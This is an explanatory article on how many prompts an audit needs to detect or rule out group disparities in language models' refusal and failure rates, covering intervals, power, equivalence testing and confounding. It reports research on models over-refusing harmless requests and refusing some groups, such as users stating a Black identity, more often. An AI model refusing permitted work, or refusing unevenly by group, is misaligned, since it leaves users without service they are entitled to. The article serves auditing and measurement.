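# How many prompts an AI safety evaluation needs to detect or rule out group disparities in refusal and failure rates

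## Refusal rates, failure rates and the statistics of a gap

Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests, but the models also refuse some harmless requests and comply with some harmful ones. An audit for group disparities checks whether these errors affect one group, such as people of one nationality or religion, more often than another. The auditor sends the model a set of prompts (written requests) for each group, labels the responses and compares the groups' error rates. Each rate comes from a limited number of prompts, so it is subject to chance error. The number of prompts therefore determines how small a difference between groups the audit can detect or rule out.

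### Two rates, two kinds of harm

The *refusal rate* is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. A high rate is good for harmful prompts and bad for harmless ones, so auditors measure it separately for each. Refusing a harmless request is called *over-refusal*. The *failure rate* is the share of harmful prompts to which the model gives an unsafe response.

Developers publish both failure rates and over-refusal rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives Fable 5.1 a failure rate of 5.33% and an over-refusal rate of 0% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation). With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer website, the failure rate was 0.47% and the over-refusal rate was 0.34%. These figures are pooled over seven languages and sixteen policy areas, which can hide differences between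 groups.

Over-refusal harms a group by giving its members worse service. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small open models about everyday situations, such as renting a room, involving Americans or North Koreans with a described mental health condition. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none. Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring the remaining text, so they would miss this difference.

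Failure harms a group by leaving it less protected, as when a model agrees to write abuse about disabled people but not about a religious minority. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both unsafe responses to toxic prompts and refusals of harmless ones in 21 open models. Airavata, a small Indian model, gave unsafe responses to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest failure rate for any group in the study. Llama 3.1 refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people.

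A group with a higher refusal rate is better protected if the prompts are harmful, but worse served if they are harmless. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often refused harmful prompts about transgender people more readily than harmful prompts about men. If an auditor mixes the two kinds of prompt, the differences could cancel out.

Refusal and failure rates also cannot substitute for each other. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and failure across their models (−0.03). *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites an evaluation of 32 frontier systems in which safety scores and over-refusal rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The two studies used different models and measures, which may account for the disagreement. Both correlations compare whole models, so neither shows which groups a model's errors affect.

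### One hundred prompts per group

In a hypothetical audit, the prompts are harmless requests, such as help with a job application or a letter to a landlord, from users who mention that they belong to group A or group B. The model refuses 5% of the requests from group A, and the auditor wants to know whether it refuses 8% of those from group B. With that gap of 3 percentage points, users in group B would be refused 60% more often.

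Suppose the true refusal rates are 5% for group A and 8% for group B, and the auditor sends 100 prompts per group. Assume for now that each group has its own prompts, the prompts are unrelated to one another, and every label is correct. The auditor will count 5 refusals for group A and 8 for group B on average, but over many repetitions with fresh prompts, group A's count would fall between 1 and 9 about 97% of the time, and group B's between 3 and 13 about 96% of the time. Group A would have more refusals than group B in roughly 15% of audits, and the counts would tie in another 8%.

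Chance can also make equal refusal rates look different. If the model refused exactly 5% of requests from each group, 41% of audits of this size would still show a difference of at least 3 points in either direction, such as 5 refusals for one group and 8 for the other.

The 200 prompts are a *sample* from the *prompt population*, the whole set of possible requests about which the audit is to draw a conclusion. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in any evaluation as random draws from a much larger set that nobody sees in full. An observed rate is then a noisy estimate of the rate in that larger set, as *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, also stresses. The estimate is noisy because the auditor happened to draw these prompts and not others, and because many models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt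 may be refused on one run and answered on the next.

This reasoning applies only to the population the auditor sampled. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, advise auditors who cannot sample the people or cases they care about to limit their conclusions to the ones they did sample. A thousand job-application prompts give a precise rate for job applications but no direct evidence about medical questions.

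### Measuring the uncertainty

The *standard error* expresses the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent prompts it is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

With 100 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points for a rate of 5% and 2.7 points for a rate of 8%. The standard error of the gap between them is √(2.2² + 2.7²), or about 3.5 points, which is larger than the 3-point gap the auditor is looking for. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, halving it takes four times as many prompts.

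A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. If the auditor counts 5 refusals in 100 prompts for group A and 8 in 100 for group B, the estimated gap is 3 points and the interval runs from −3.8 to +9.8. The data are compatible with a model that refuses group B almost 10 points more often, or one that refuses group A nearly 4 points more often.

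If many auditors repeated the exercise and all the assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes that mistake in a list of 25 misreadings. The list also covers overlapping intervals: two groups' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The auditor therefore needs an interval for the gap itself.

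The calculation above uses a normal approximation, but refusal counts are often too small for it. A model that refuses 0.34% of harmless requests, the rate Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1 on its website, would refuse none of 100 prompts about 71% of the time. In that case the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never refuses. Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with a large number of questions. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred data points (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation).

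Better intervals are easy to compute. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on simulated yes-or-no data, and the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals scored best. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising, given the standard error at that rate. For no refusals in 100 prompts, it runs from 0% to 3.7%. For 5 refusals, it runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, while the simple formula gives 0.7% to 9.3%.

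### Testing for a gap

A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the true gap is zero. The auditor computes a *P value*: the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption were correct. For 5 refusals against 8 the standard test gives about 0.39. (This is close to the 41% above. The two differ slightly because the test uses a combined rate for both groups and the normal approximation.)

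The *significance level* is the p-value below which the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. The auditor sets it before seeing the data, by convention at 0.05. At that level, if the two rates are equal, the auditor will wrongly find a gap about 5% of the time. A result of 5 refusals against 8 is far from significant. If group A had 5 refusals, group B would need at least 13 for the gap to be significant.

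*Power* is the probability that the test detects a gap of a stated size when the gap exists. If the true rates are 5% and 8%, an audit with 100 prompts per group has a power of about 13%, so it would miss the 3-point gap roughly seven times in eight. An audit that did find a statistically significant gap would overstate it, because no observed gap as small as 3 points can reach significance in a sample of this size.

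Auditors usually aim for a power of 80%. The *minimum detectable gap* is the smallest true gap that a design detects with that probability. With 100 prompts per group and a refusal rate of 5% in group A, it is about 12 points, so the model would have to refuse around 17% of group B's requests for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kashif and colleagues could find a clear disparity with only 60 responses per nationality because Llama 3.1's refusal rates were 38 points apart. A sample that small would be close to useless for detecting a gap of 3 points.

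### Gap, parity or neither

An audit may find a gap, show parity, or produce data too weak to decide. Parity means that the true gap is no larger than a *margin*, the largest gap the auditor will treat as negligible, which must be declared before seeing the data. It doesn't require identical rates because no finite sample could establish them. *Conditional equivalence testing* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) shows how to read the three outcomes, which it calls positive, negative and inconclusive, from confidence intervals. The examples below assume a margin of 2 percentage points.

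| Conclusion | Condition | Example of an interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gap found | The 95% interval excludes zero | +1 to +5 points |
| Parity shown | The 90% interval lies entirely within the margin | −1 to +1.5 points |
| Inconclusive | Neither condition holds | −3.8 to +9.8 points (5 refusals against 8) |

The first two conditions can both hold. With a very large sample, an interval from +0.3 to +1.6 points would show that the gap is real but too small to matter by the auditor's own standard. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, treat this as a detectable but practically irrelevant difference, while Campbell and Gustafson classify it as a positive result with a note on its size. Either way, the auditor should report the size of the gap along with the verdict.

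A non-significant result on its own does not show parity, because an auditor can fail to reject the hypothesis of no gap either when the rates are close or when the sample is small. If the counts had been equal, with 5 refusals in each group, the P value would be 1, the highest possible, but the 90% interval for the gap would run from about −5 to +5 points. That range includes disparities well over the 2-point margin. To support parity, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which starts from the hypothesis that the gap is at least as large as the margin and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject it. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company auditing its own model might prefer this test, while an outside auditor who wants to demonstrate unfairness would keep the usual starting hypothesis of no gap.

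Even people with statistical training often read a non-significant result as showing no effect. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles that mentioned a non-significant finding. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles treat the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raise the possibility of a real effect that the study missed. Presentation makes some difference. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) describe research on Australian students in which 39% read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, against 13% when they saw a confidence interval. If an auditor reports "no significant difference in refusals" after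 200 prompts, readers may therefore conclude that the model is fair when the sample was just too small to tell. Reporting "a gap of 3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to +9.8" makes that mistake much less likely.

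## Choosing the groups, the prompts and the rate to compare

The hypothetical audit compares how often a model refuses harmless requests from two groups of users who mention which group they belong to. The auditor could instead have identified users by dialect, sent harmful prompts, or compared the two rates as a ratio. These choices determine what a gap means, and some change the number of prompts needed by a factor of ten or more.

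### How a prompt signals a group

A prompt can signal a group in at least four ways. The user may state an identity, write in a dialect, or write in another language. The group may also be the subject of the request, whoever the user is, as in the prompts about North Koreans that Kashif and colleagues used. A model may treat the same group differently depending on which signal the prompt contains.

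In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stated identity with dialect. They took 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics from BOLD, a public collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia such as "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical". They asked two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, to respond to each opening in one short sentence.

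Each opening appeared in six versions. In three, the user was a male sales executive who said he was Black, White or Singaporean. The other three had no biography and differed only in whether the instruction was written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard American English. Qwen refused nothing. Gemma's refusals were as follows.

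| Signal in the prompt | Refusals out of 2,201 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 637 | 28.9% |
| User says he is White | 455 | 20.7% |
| User says he is Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% |
| AAVE, no biography | 119 | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no biography | 100 | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no biography | 18 | 0.8% |

When users stated their identity, Gemma refused Black users 8.3 points more often than White users, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 10.8 points. The gap between AAVE and standard English was 0.9 points, with a 90% interval from −0.2 to +1.9. Both intervals treat the versions as independent samples, although the versions used the same prompts. Under the rules in the previous section, with a margin of 2 points, an auditor would find a gap between Black and White users when using stated identities but narrowly find parity when using dialects.

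Haq and Saldías also fitted a logistic mixed-effects model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It gives each prompt its own baseline because some prompts are often refused whoever sends them. They used the model to calculate average marginal effects, which are the average changes in the predicted probability of refusal when only the user's profile changes. Saying "Black" instead of "White" raised the probability by 7.5 percentage points, and saying "Singaporean" lowered it by 1.8. Compared with standard English, AAVE raised it by 0.6 points and Singlish lowered it by 3.5. These estimates are close to the raw differences in the table because every version used the same prompts.

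The paper describes dialect as a "jailbreak" that cuts refusals almost to zero, but the counts support this only for Singlish. Without a biography, Gemma refused slightly more often in AAVE than in standard English. The large drop came from leaving out the biography. The refusal rate was 20.7% when the user said he was White and 4.5% for standard English with no biography. The regression groups standard English without a biography with the two dialects as "implicit", so its estimated effect of dialect includes the effect of omitting the biography. To isolate dialect, an auditor should compare each dialect with standard English and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

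Haq and Saldías used only one instruction for each dialect, so the Singlish result may depend on how that instruction was worded. 98% of the refusals were requests for clarification or for the rest of the sentence, which other auditors might not label as refusals.

The signal to test depends on how people use the product. Haq and Saldías point out that chatbots with a memory can carry a user's stated identity into later conversations, which makes a test with biographies more relevant. For a service whose users rarely describe themselves, dialect is a more realistic signal. In a comparison between languages, a translated request may be vaguer or more alarming than the original, and the model may be reacting to that difference rather than to the language.

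When the prompt is about a group, the audit measures how a model handles content about that group, regardless of who is asking. Al Hasan and Biswas did this with ToxiGen, a set of about 251,000 toxic and benign statements covering 13 groups, with 15,499 to 20,945 statements per group. The user can also belong to the group the prompt is about. For example, one benign prompt came from someone who was proud to be Jewish, and Llama 3 8B refused it on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

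Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Their figures clearly support this only for Airavata, whose failure rate was highest for prompts about mental disability. DeepSeek-R1 7B showed the opposite pattern. It gave unsafe responses to 0.05% of toxic prompts about mental disability, its lowest rate for any group, and to 0.59% of those about Jewish people, its highest.

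### Which rate, and on which prompts

After choosing the groups, an auditor has to decide whether to measure over-refusal, failure or both. Al Hasan and Biswas found models with every combination of the two on OR-Bench, a benchmark made mostly of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
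| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was near zero (P = 0.89). But 21 models are too few to show that the two kinds of error are "effectively orthogonal", or unrelated, as Al Hasan and Biswas conclude, because the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to +0.41. The table is better evidence for measuring both rates. DeepSeek-R1 rarely refuses harmless prompts but fails on almost a third of harmful ones, and an auditor who measured only the first rate would miss those failures.

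Over-refusal and failure rates need separate sets of prompts, each large enough for its own comparison. OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless prompts but 655 harmful ones. For DeepSeek-R1, the 95% interval is ±0.04 percentage points for over-refusal and ±3.5 points for failure. If an auditor split the 655 harmful prompts equally between two groups, and one group's failure rate was 5%, the smallest detectable gap would be about 6 points.

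A model's over-refusal rate also depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. Llama 3 8B refused 2.8% of them on BOLD, 4.2% on XSTest (a small set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process), 11.1% on OR-Bench and 17.1% on ToxiGen. Airavata refused 0.6% on BOLD and 50% on ToxiGen. The auditor therefore has to decide which requests the rate should describe before sampling them.

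### When the groups' prompts differ

Refusal rates vary so much with the type of request that two groups can have different rates simply because their prompts are different. Suppose the auditor expands the hypothetical audit to 1,000 harmless prompts per group. Some are everyday requests, such as help with a job application, and the rest are questions about medication. The model refuses 2% of everyday requests and 17% of medication questions, whichever group the user belongs to. If group B's prompts include twice as many medication questions as group A's, group B will have a higher overall refusal rate.

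| | Everyday requests refused | Medication questions refused | All prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16 of 800 (2%) | 34 of 200 (17%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Group B | 12 of 600 (2%) | 68 of 400 (17%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

The overall gap of 3 points is statistically significant by a standard test (95% interval 0.8 to 5.2), but there is no gap within either type of request. This is *confounding*, in which a third factor, here the type of request, differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions would only make the auditor more confident in a misleading result.

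Confounding can also hide a gap. If the model refused group A on 2% of everyday requests and 17% of medication questions, and group B on 4% and 20%, it would refuse group B more often on both. But if medication questions made up 40% of group A's prompts and 25% of group B's, both groups would have an overall refusal rate of 8%.

Al Hasan and Biswas correct for one form of this problem. Models refuse toxic prompts more often than benign ones, so a group that appears more often in toxic prompts will tend to have a higher refusal rate. They calculate what each group's rate would be if its prompts had the same mix as the whole benchmark:

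adjusted rate = (rate on benign prompts × benign share of the benchmark) + (rate on toxic prompts × toxic share of the benchmark).

Statisticians call this method *direct standardisation*. In the example, 70% of the 2,000 prompts are everyday requests and 30% are medication questions, so the adjusted rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 17% = 6.5% for both groups, and the gap disappears.

Al Hasan and Biswas then subtract the adjusted rate from the observed one to get the part of a group's refusal rate that comes from its prompt mix. By their formula, this difference doesn't measure how the model treats the group, although a caption in their paper calls positive values "over-protection". For Llama 3 8B on ToxiGen, the largest value was +1.16 points, for physical disability, and the lowest was −0.96, for women. The mix alone therefore adds 2.1 points to the observed difference between those two groups,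 even though toxic and benign prompts are almost equally common in ToxiGen as a whole. That is small beside the model's 17% over-refusal rate, but large enough to matter in an audit looking for a 3-point gap.

Giving both groups the same mix of prompts from the start is better than adjusting afterwards. In the example, the gap has a standard error of 1.11 points after adjustment, compared with 1.06 if each group had 700 everyday requests and 300 medication questions. Adjusting would therefore take about 10% more prompts to reach the same precision. The number of extra prompts would grow as the two mixes moved further apart, and if one group had no medication questions at all, no adjustment could recover its rate on them.

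Checking each type of request separately takes many more prompts. With 200 medication questions for group A and 400 for group B, the 95% interval for the gap extends about 6.4 points either side of the estimate. Even if the observed rates were identical, the auditor could not rule out a gap of several points on medication questions.

Adjustment is not always appropriate, however. If members of group B really ask more medication questions, their unadjusted refusal rate of 8% describes the service they receive, and the developer could improve that service by making the model less cautious about medication. The adjusted rate measures only whether the model treats similar requests differently depending on the group. An auditor can report both rates if the unadjusted one comes from a sample of real use. If the mix of prompts is only an accident of how someone built the benchmark, the unadjusted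 gap has no useful interpretation.

The adjusted gap also depends on the mix of requests the auditor chooses. Suppose the model treats both groups alike on everyday requests but refuses group B 10 points more often on medication questions. The overall gap is 1 point if medication questions make up 10% of the mix and 4 points if they make up 40%. With a margin of 2 points, the model would meet the standard for parity under the first mix but not the second. The auditor should therefore set both the mix and the margin before seeing the data.

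Haq and Saldías avoided confounding by using the same openings in every version, but the mix of topics still affects their absolute rates. They aimed for equal numbers of prompts from the four topics. Among users with a biography, political prompts raised the probability of refusal by 8.2 points and religious prompts by 4.8, compared with prompts about gender. A set with fewer political prompts would probably have produced fewer refusals for every profile.

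### Differences and ratios

The auditor can compare two rates by subtracting or dividing them. If a model refuses 1% of requests from one group and 2% from another, the difference is 1 percentage point, or 10 extra refusals per 1,000 requests, and the ratio is 2. If it refuses 40% and 41%, the difference is the same but the ratio is 1.025.

The difference between two groups' refusal rates measures how many additional refusals one group receives, so it suits questions about the total burden on users. The ratio measures how unequally the model distributes its refusals. When a model rarely refuses anyone, the difference can look trivial even if the ratio is large. The same applies to failure rates. In the Al Hasan and Biswas study, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 0.20% of toxic prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims, which is a difference of only 0.16 points but a ratio of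 about 5.

The difference between two groups' rates and the ratio of those rates can rank disparities in opposite orders. In Gemma's results, the gap between users who said they were Black and those who said they were White is 8.3 points, with a ratio of 1.4. The gap between standard English and Singlish is smaller, at 3.7 points, but its ratio is 5.6.

Ratios have two practical drawbacks. They depend on whether the auditor counts refusals or answers. A model that refuses 2% of one group's requests and 1% of the other's is twice as likely to refuse the first group, but only about 1% less likely to answer it. Ratios are also unstable when refusals are rare. If a group's true refusal rate is 1%, a sample of 100 prompts will contain no refusals 37% of the time, and the ratio is undefined if that group's rate is the denominator.

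Regression models like the one Haq and Saldías used usually report a third measure, the *odds ratio*. The odds of refusal are the probability of refusal divided by the probability of an answer. For refusal rates of 5% and 8%, the odds ratio is 1.65, close to the ordinary ratio of 1.6, but the two diverge as refusals become common. With a stated Black identity, the number of refusals rose by 40%, from 455 to 637. Haq and Saldías summarise this effect as a "400% increase in the odds of refusal", which a reader could easily take to mean several times as many refusals.

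Much of the discrepancy comes from the separate baseline for each prompt. In a regression that pools the biography and dialect versions, the odds ratio for Black profiles compared with White ones is 1.52 without these baselines and 4.19 with them. The larger figure describes how the odds change for a given prompt. Most prompts had the same outcome in all six versions, and only 706 switched between refusal and an answer, so a change of profile can strongly affect borderline prompts but move the overall rate much less. An auditor who reports an odds ratio should therefore also give the two refusal rates.

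The number of prompts needed depends heavily on whether the gap between groups is measured as a difference or a ratio. To detect a 1-percentage-point difference with 80% power, an auditor needs about 2,300 prompts per group if the rates are 1% and 2%, but about 38,000 if they are 40% and 41%, because chance variation is much greater for rates near 50%. Detecting a doubling of the refusal rate takes fewer prompts when the rates are higher, with roughly two dozen per group needed for 40% and 80%, compared with about 2,300 for 1% and 2%.

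The margin for parity must also suit the size of the rates. A 2-point margin may be reasonable when group A's refusal rate is 5%. But Claude Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate on Anthropic's website was 0.34%. If one group had that rate and another had a rate five times as high, the gap would be 1.4 points, which would count as parity under a 2-point margin. For models that seldom refuse harmless requests, the auditor needs either a much smaller margin in points or a margin expressed as a ratio.

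### What developers report

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), but the main results tables in its September 2026 system card don't give separate rates for any language or group of users. The tables include intervals, such as 0.34% ± 0.06 percentage points for over-refusal on the website, but not the number of prompts. The card covers political even-handedness and a bias benchmark separately. Anthropic announced the model's successor in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

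The interval gives a rough estimate of the missing number of responses. If it is a 95% interval and the responses are independent, a rate of 0.34% ± 0.06 points requires about 36,000 responses. An equal split between seven languages would give each a little over 5,000, enough to measure a rate of 0.34% to within about 0.16 points. On those assumptions, Anthropic could publish useful over-refusal rates by language without collecting more data. The figure would be lower if many of the prompts are translations of one another, since their outcomes may be related.

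Pooled rates can also hide large differences between topics. An online summary (*Section 8*) of Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives a failure rate of 2.16% on harmful requests overall but above 25% on requests about illegal and controlled substances. It also mentions "minimal differences" between the seven languages, but without the rates and their intervals, a reader cannot tell whether those differences are a tenth of a percentage point or a whole point, nearly half the overall failure rate.

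OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. The gap between groups can grow even when a model improves overall. If a new model cut refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 1% for group A and from 8% to 7% for group B, the average for two equally large groups would fall from 6.5% to 4%, but the gap would double from 3 to 6 percentage points.

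## How many independent prompts are needed to detect a gap

The hypothetical audit started with 100 prompts per group, but it needs about 1,059 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between refusal rates of 5% and 8%. Like the earlier calculations, this one assumes *independent* prompts, meaning that each group gets separate prompts and all of them are unrelated to one another.

*Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant et al., 2018), a guide to planning clinical studies, lists four inputs to a sample size calculation: the significance level, the power, the smallest difference that matters and the variance of the outcome. An auditor comparing refusal rates doesn't need to estimate the variance separately, because the rates determine it. The auditor therefore chooses a significance level and a power, usually 5% and 80%, along with the refusal rate expected for group A and the rate for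 group B that the audit should be able to distinguish from it.

### Deriving the formula

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' true refusal rates, *p̄* is their average, and *n* is the number of prompts per group. The gap the auditor observes varies from one sample of prompts to the next and, if *n* is large enough, approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The calculation compares this curve's position with and without a true gap.

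With no true gap, the curve has its centre at zero. Both groups then share a single refusal rate, for which the best estimate is *p̄*, and the standard error of the gap is √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *n*). A normal variable falls more than 1.96 standard errors from its centre 5% of the time. At the 5% significance level, the auditor therefore declares a gap when the observed difference, in either direction, exceeds

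threshold = 1.96 × √( 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *n* ).

With a true gap, the curve has its centre at *p*₂ − *p*₁, and its standard error depends on the two separate rates. For a power of 80%, 80% of this curve must lie above the threshold. In any normal distribution, 80% of the values lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre, so

threshold = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) − 0.84 × √( [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n* ).

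Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *n* gives the formula in Hickey and colleagues' guide:

*n* = [ *z*(1 − α/2) × √( 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) ) + *z*(1 − β) × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) ]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and *z*(*q*) is the value that a standard normal variable is below with probability *q*. At 5% significance and 80% power, the two *z*-values are the 1.96 and 0.84 above.

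For rates of 5% and 8%, the average is 6.5%. The first term in the square brackets is 1.96 × √0.12155 = 0.683, and the second is 0.84 × √0.1211 = 0.293. They sum to 0.976. Squaring that gives 0.953, and dividing by 0.03² gives 1,059 prompts per group. With that many prompts, the threshold is 2.1 percentage points. The observed gaps centre on 3 points with a standard error of 1.07 points, so four in five exceed the threshold.

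The same equations give the power for a fixed number of prompts. With 100 prompts per group, the threshold is 6.8 points, more than twice the true gap, and the power is about 14%. (The 13% in the first section comes from adding up the exact probabilities.) The power rises to 27% with 250 prompts per group, 49% with 500 and 78% with 1,000. An auditor who wants 90% power, which lowers the chance of missing the gap from one in five to one in ten, needs about 1,420 prompts per group.

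Detecting a gap takes fewer prompts than measuring it precisely. If the audit with 1,059 prompts per group observed a gap of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.9 to 5.1 points. The auditor could say that the model refuses group B more often, but not whether the gap is one point or five. Hickey and colleagues describe choosing a sample size to reach a target interval width instead of a target power. To narrow the interval to ±1 point, the audit would need about 4,650 prompts per group.

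### The chi-squared test

Many statistics packages compare two rates with Pearson's chi-squared test, which starts from a 2 by 2 table of counts. The table below shows the counts for the original audit of 100 prompts per group. The counts in brackets are those expected if both groups had the combined refusal rate of 6.5%.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 (6.5) | 95 (93.5) | 100 |
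| Group B | 8 (6.5) | 92 (93.5) | 100 |

The chi-squared statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over the four cells. Here it is 2 × 1.5²/6.5 + 2 × 1.5²/93.5 = 0.74. The *z*-statistic used above is the observed gap divided by its standard error under the null hypothesis, or 0.03/0.0349 = 0.86. Its square is also 0.74.

The two always agree. All four cells differ from their expected counts by the same amount, because the rows and columns must still add up to the same totals. With *n* prompts per group and an observed gap *g*, that amount is *ng*/2. Two of the expected counts are *np̄* and the other two are *n*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is now the observed combined rate, so

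χ² = (*ng*/2)² × [ 2/(*np̄*) + 2/(*n*(1 − *p̄*)) ] = *g*² / [ 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n* ] = *z*².

The University of Texas' *Supplement to Chapter 26*, a course handout, works through the algebra for groups of any size. The chi-squared test's critical value, 3.84, is the square of the z-test's, 1.96, so both tests give the same P value and need the same number of prompts. The chi-squared statistic omits only the sign of the gap, which the auditor can see from the two rates.

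### Small gaps and rare events

The table applies the formula to other pairs of rates, at 5% significance and 80% power. The last column shows the expected number of refusals or failures in each group.

| Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Gap (points) | Prompts per group | Expected refusals or failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 | 106 | 5 and 18 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 | 435 | 22 and 44 |
| 5% | 8% | 3 | 1,059 | 53 and 85 |
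| 5% | 6.5% | 1.5 | 3,780 | 189 and 246 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 2,319 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.34% | 0.68% | 0.34 | 6,889 | 23 and 47 |
| 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.16 | 7,349 | 3 and 15 |

The first row is close to the limit of the original audit, which had a minimum detectable gap of about 12 points.

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Going from 3 points to 1.5 multiplies the number by 3.6 rather than 4, because group B's rate also falls, from 8% to 6.5%, and outcomes vary less at the lower rate. When the two rates are close, *n* is about 16 × *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) divided by the square of the gap, which gives 1,080 for the running example.

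When refusals are rare, the number of refusals an auditor needs to observe depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two groups' refusal rates. Detecting a doubling takes about 23 refusals in one group and 46 in the other. If the lower rate were 0.34%, Claude Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate on Anthropic's website, collecting that many would take nearly 6,900 prompts per group.

A larger ratio can be detected with fewer events, but collecting them can still take many prompts. The last row uses the failure rates that Al Hasan and Biswas found for Llama 3.1 8B on toxic prompts about Muslims and about women. These rates differ fivefold, so about 3 failures in one group and 15 in the other are enough, but collecting them takes more than 7,300 harmful prompts per group. If about half of ToxiGen's statements about each group are toxic, even ToxiGen is only just large enough to detect this disparity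 reliably. If the rates were instead 4% and 20%, which is the same ratio, 64 prompts per group would be enough.

### Choosing the rates in advance

Choosing the target gap requires a judgement about which disparities matter, and Hickey and colleagues stress that a statistician cannot make it alone. Earlier findings help show which gaps are realistic. *Biases in the Blind Spot (2026)*, a search for biases that language models fail to mention, reports effects averaging 3.4 percentage points and ranging from 1.5 to 6.0. At a baseline rate of 5%, detecting the largest of these effects would take 320 prompts per group, and detecting the smallest would take 3,780. The average probably overstates the typical bias, because it includes only effects that passed a significance test, and smaller effects were less likely to pass.

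The auditor also has to guess the baseline rate. Singh and colleagues suggest using data from earlier audits or running a small pilot, but a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If the model refused 5 of 100 pilot prompts, the 95% interval for its refusal rate would run from 2.2% to 11.2%. To detect a 3-point gap, the audit would need 621 prompts per group at the lower end of that range and 1,933 at the upper end. Hickey and colleagues advise planning for the largest sample size among the plausible scenarios. They also recommend reporting every assumption behind the calculation, including both expected rates, not only their difference.

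Unusable data, such as responses that a technical fault cuts short, can increase the number further. If the auditor expects to lose 5% of the responses at random, dividing by 0.95 raises the number from 1,059 to 1,115. This correction works only if the losses are unrelated to the group and the outcome. If a separate safety filter blocks group B's requests before they reach the model, those blocks may be the disparity that the audit is meant to detect, so the auditor should not discard them as missing data.

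The other problem is a weak group signal, which occurs when the model fails to detect some of the cues that identify a user's group. Hickey and colleagues describe a similar problem in the Arterial Revascularization Trial, which compared two kinds of heart bypass surgery. Its planners wanted a 90% chance of detecting a difference between death rates of 20% and 25%, and calculated that they needed 1,464 patients per arm. (The formula above gives the same figure, although they used a method for survival times.) But 16.4% of the patients assigned to one operation did not receive it, which tends to shrink the measured difference between the two arms. In an audit, suppose the model missed the cue in a fifth of group B's prompts and treated them like group A's. Group B's refusal rate would fall from 8% to 7.4%, and the audit would need 1,584 prompts per group instead of 1,059.

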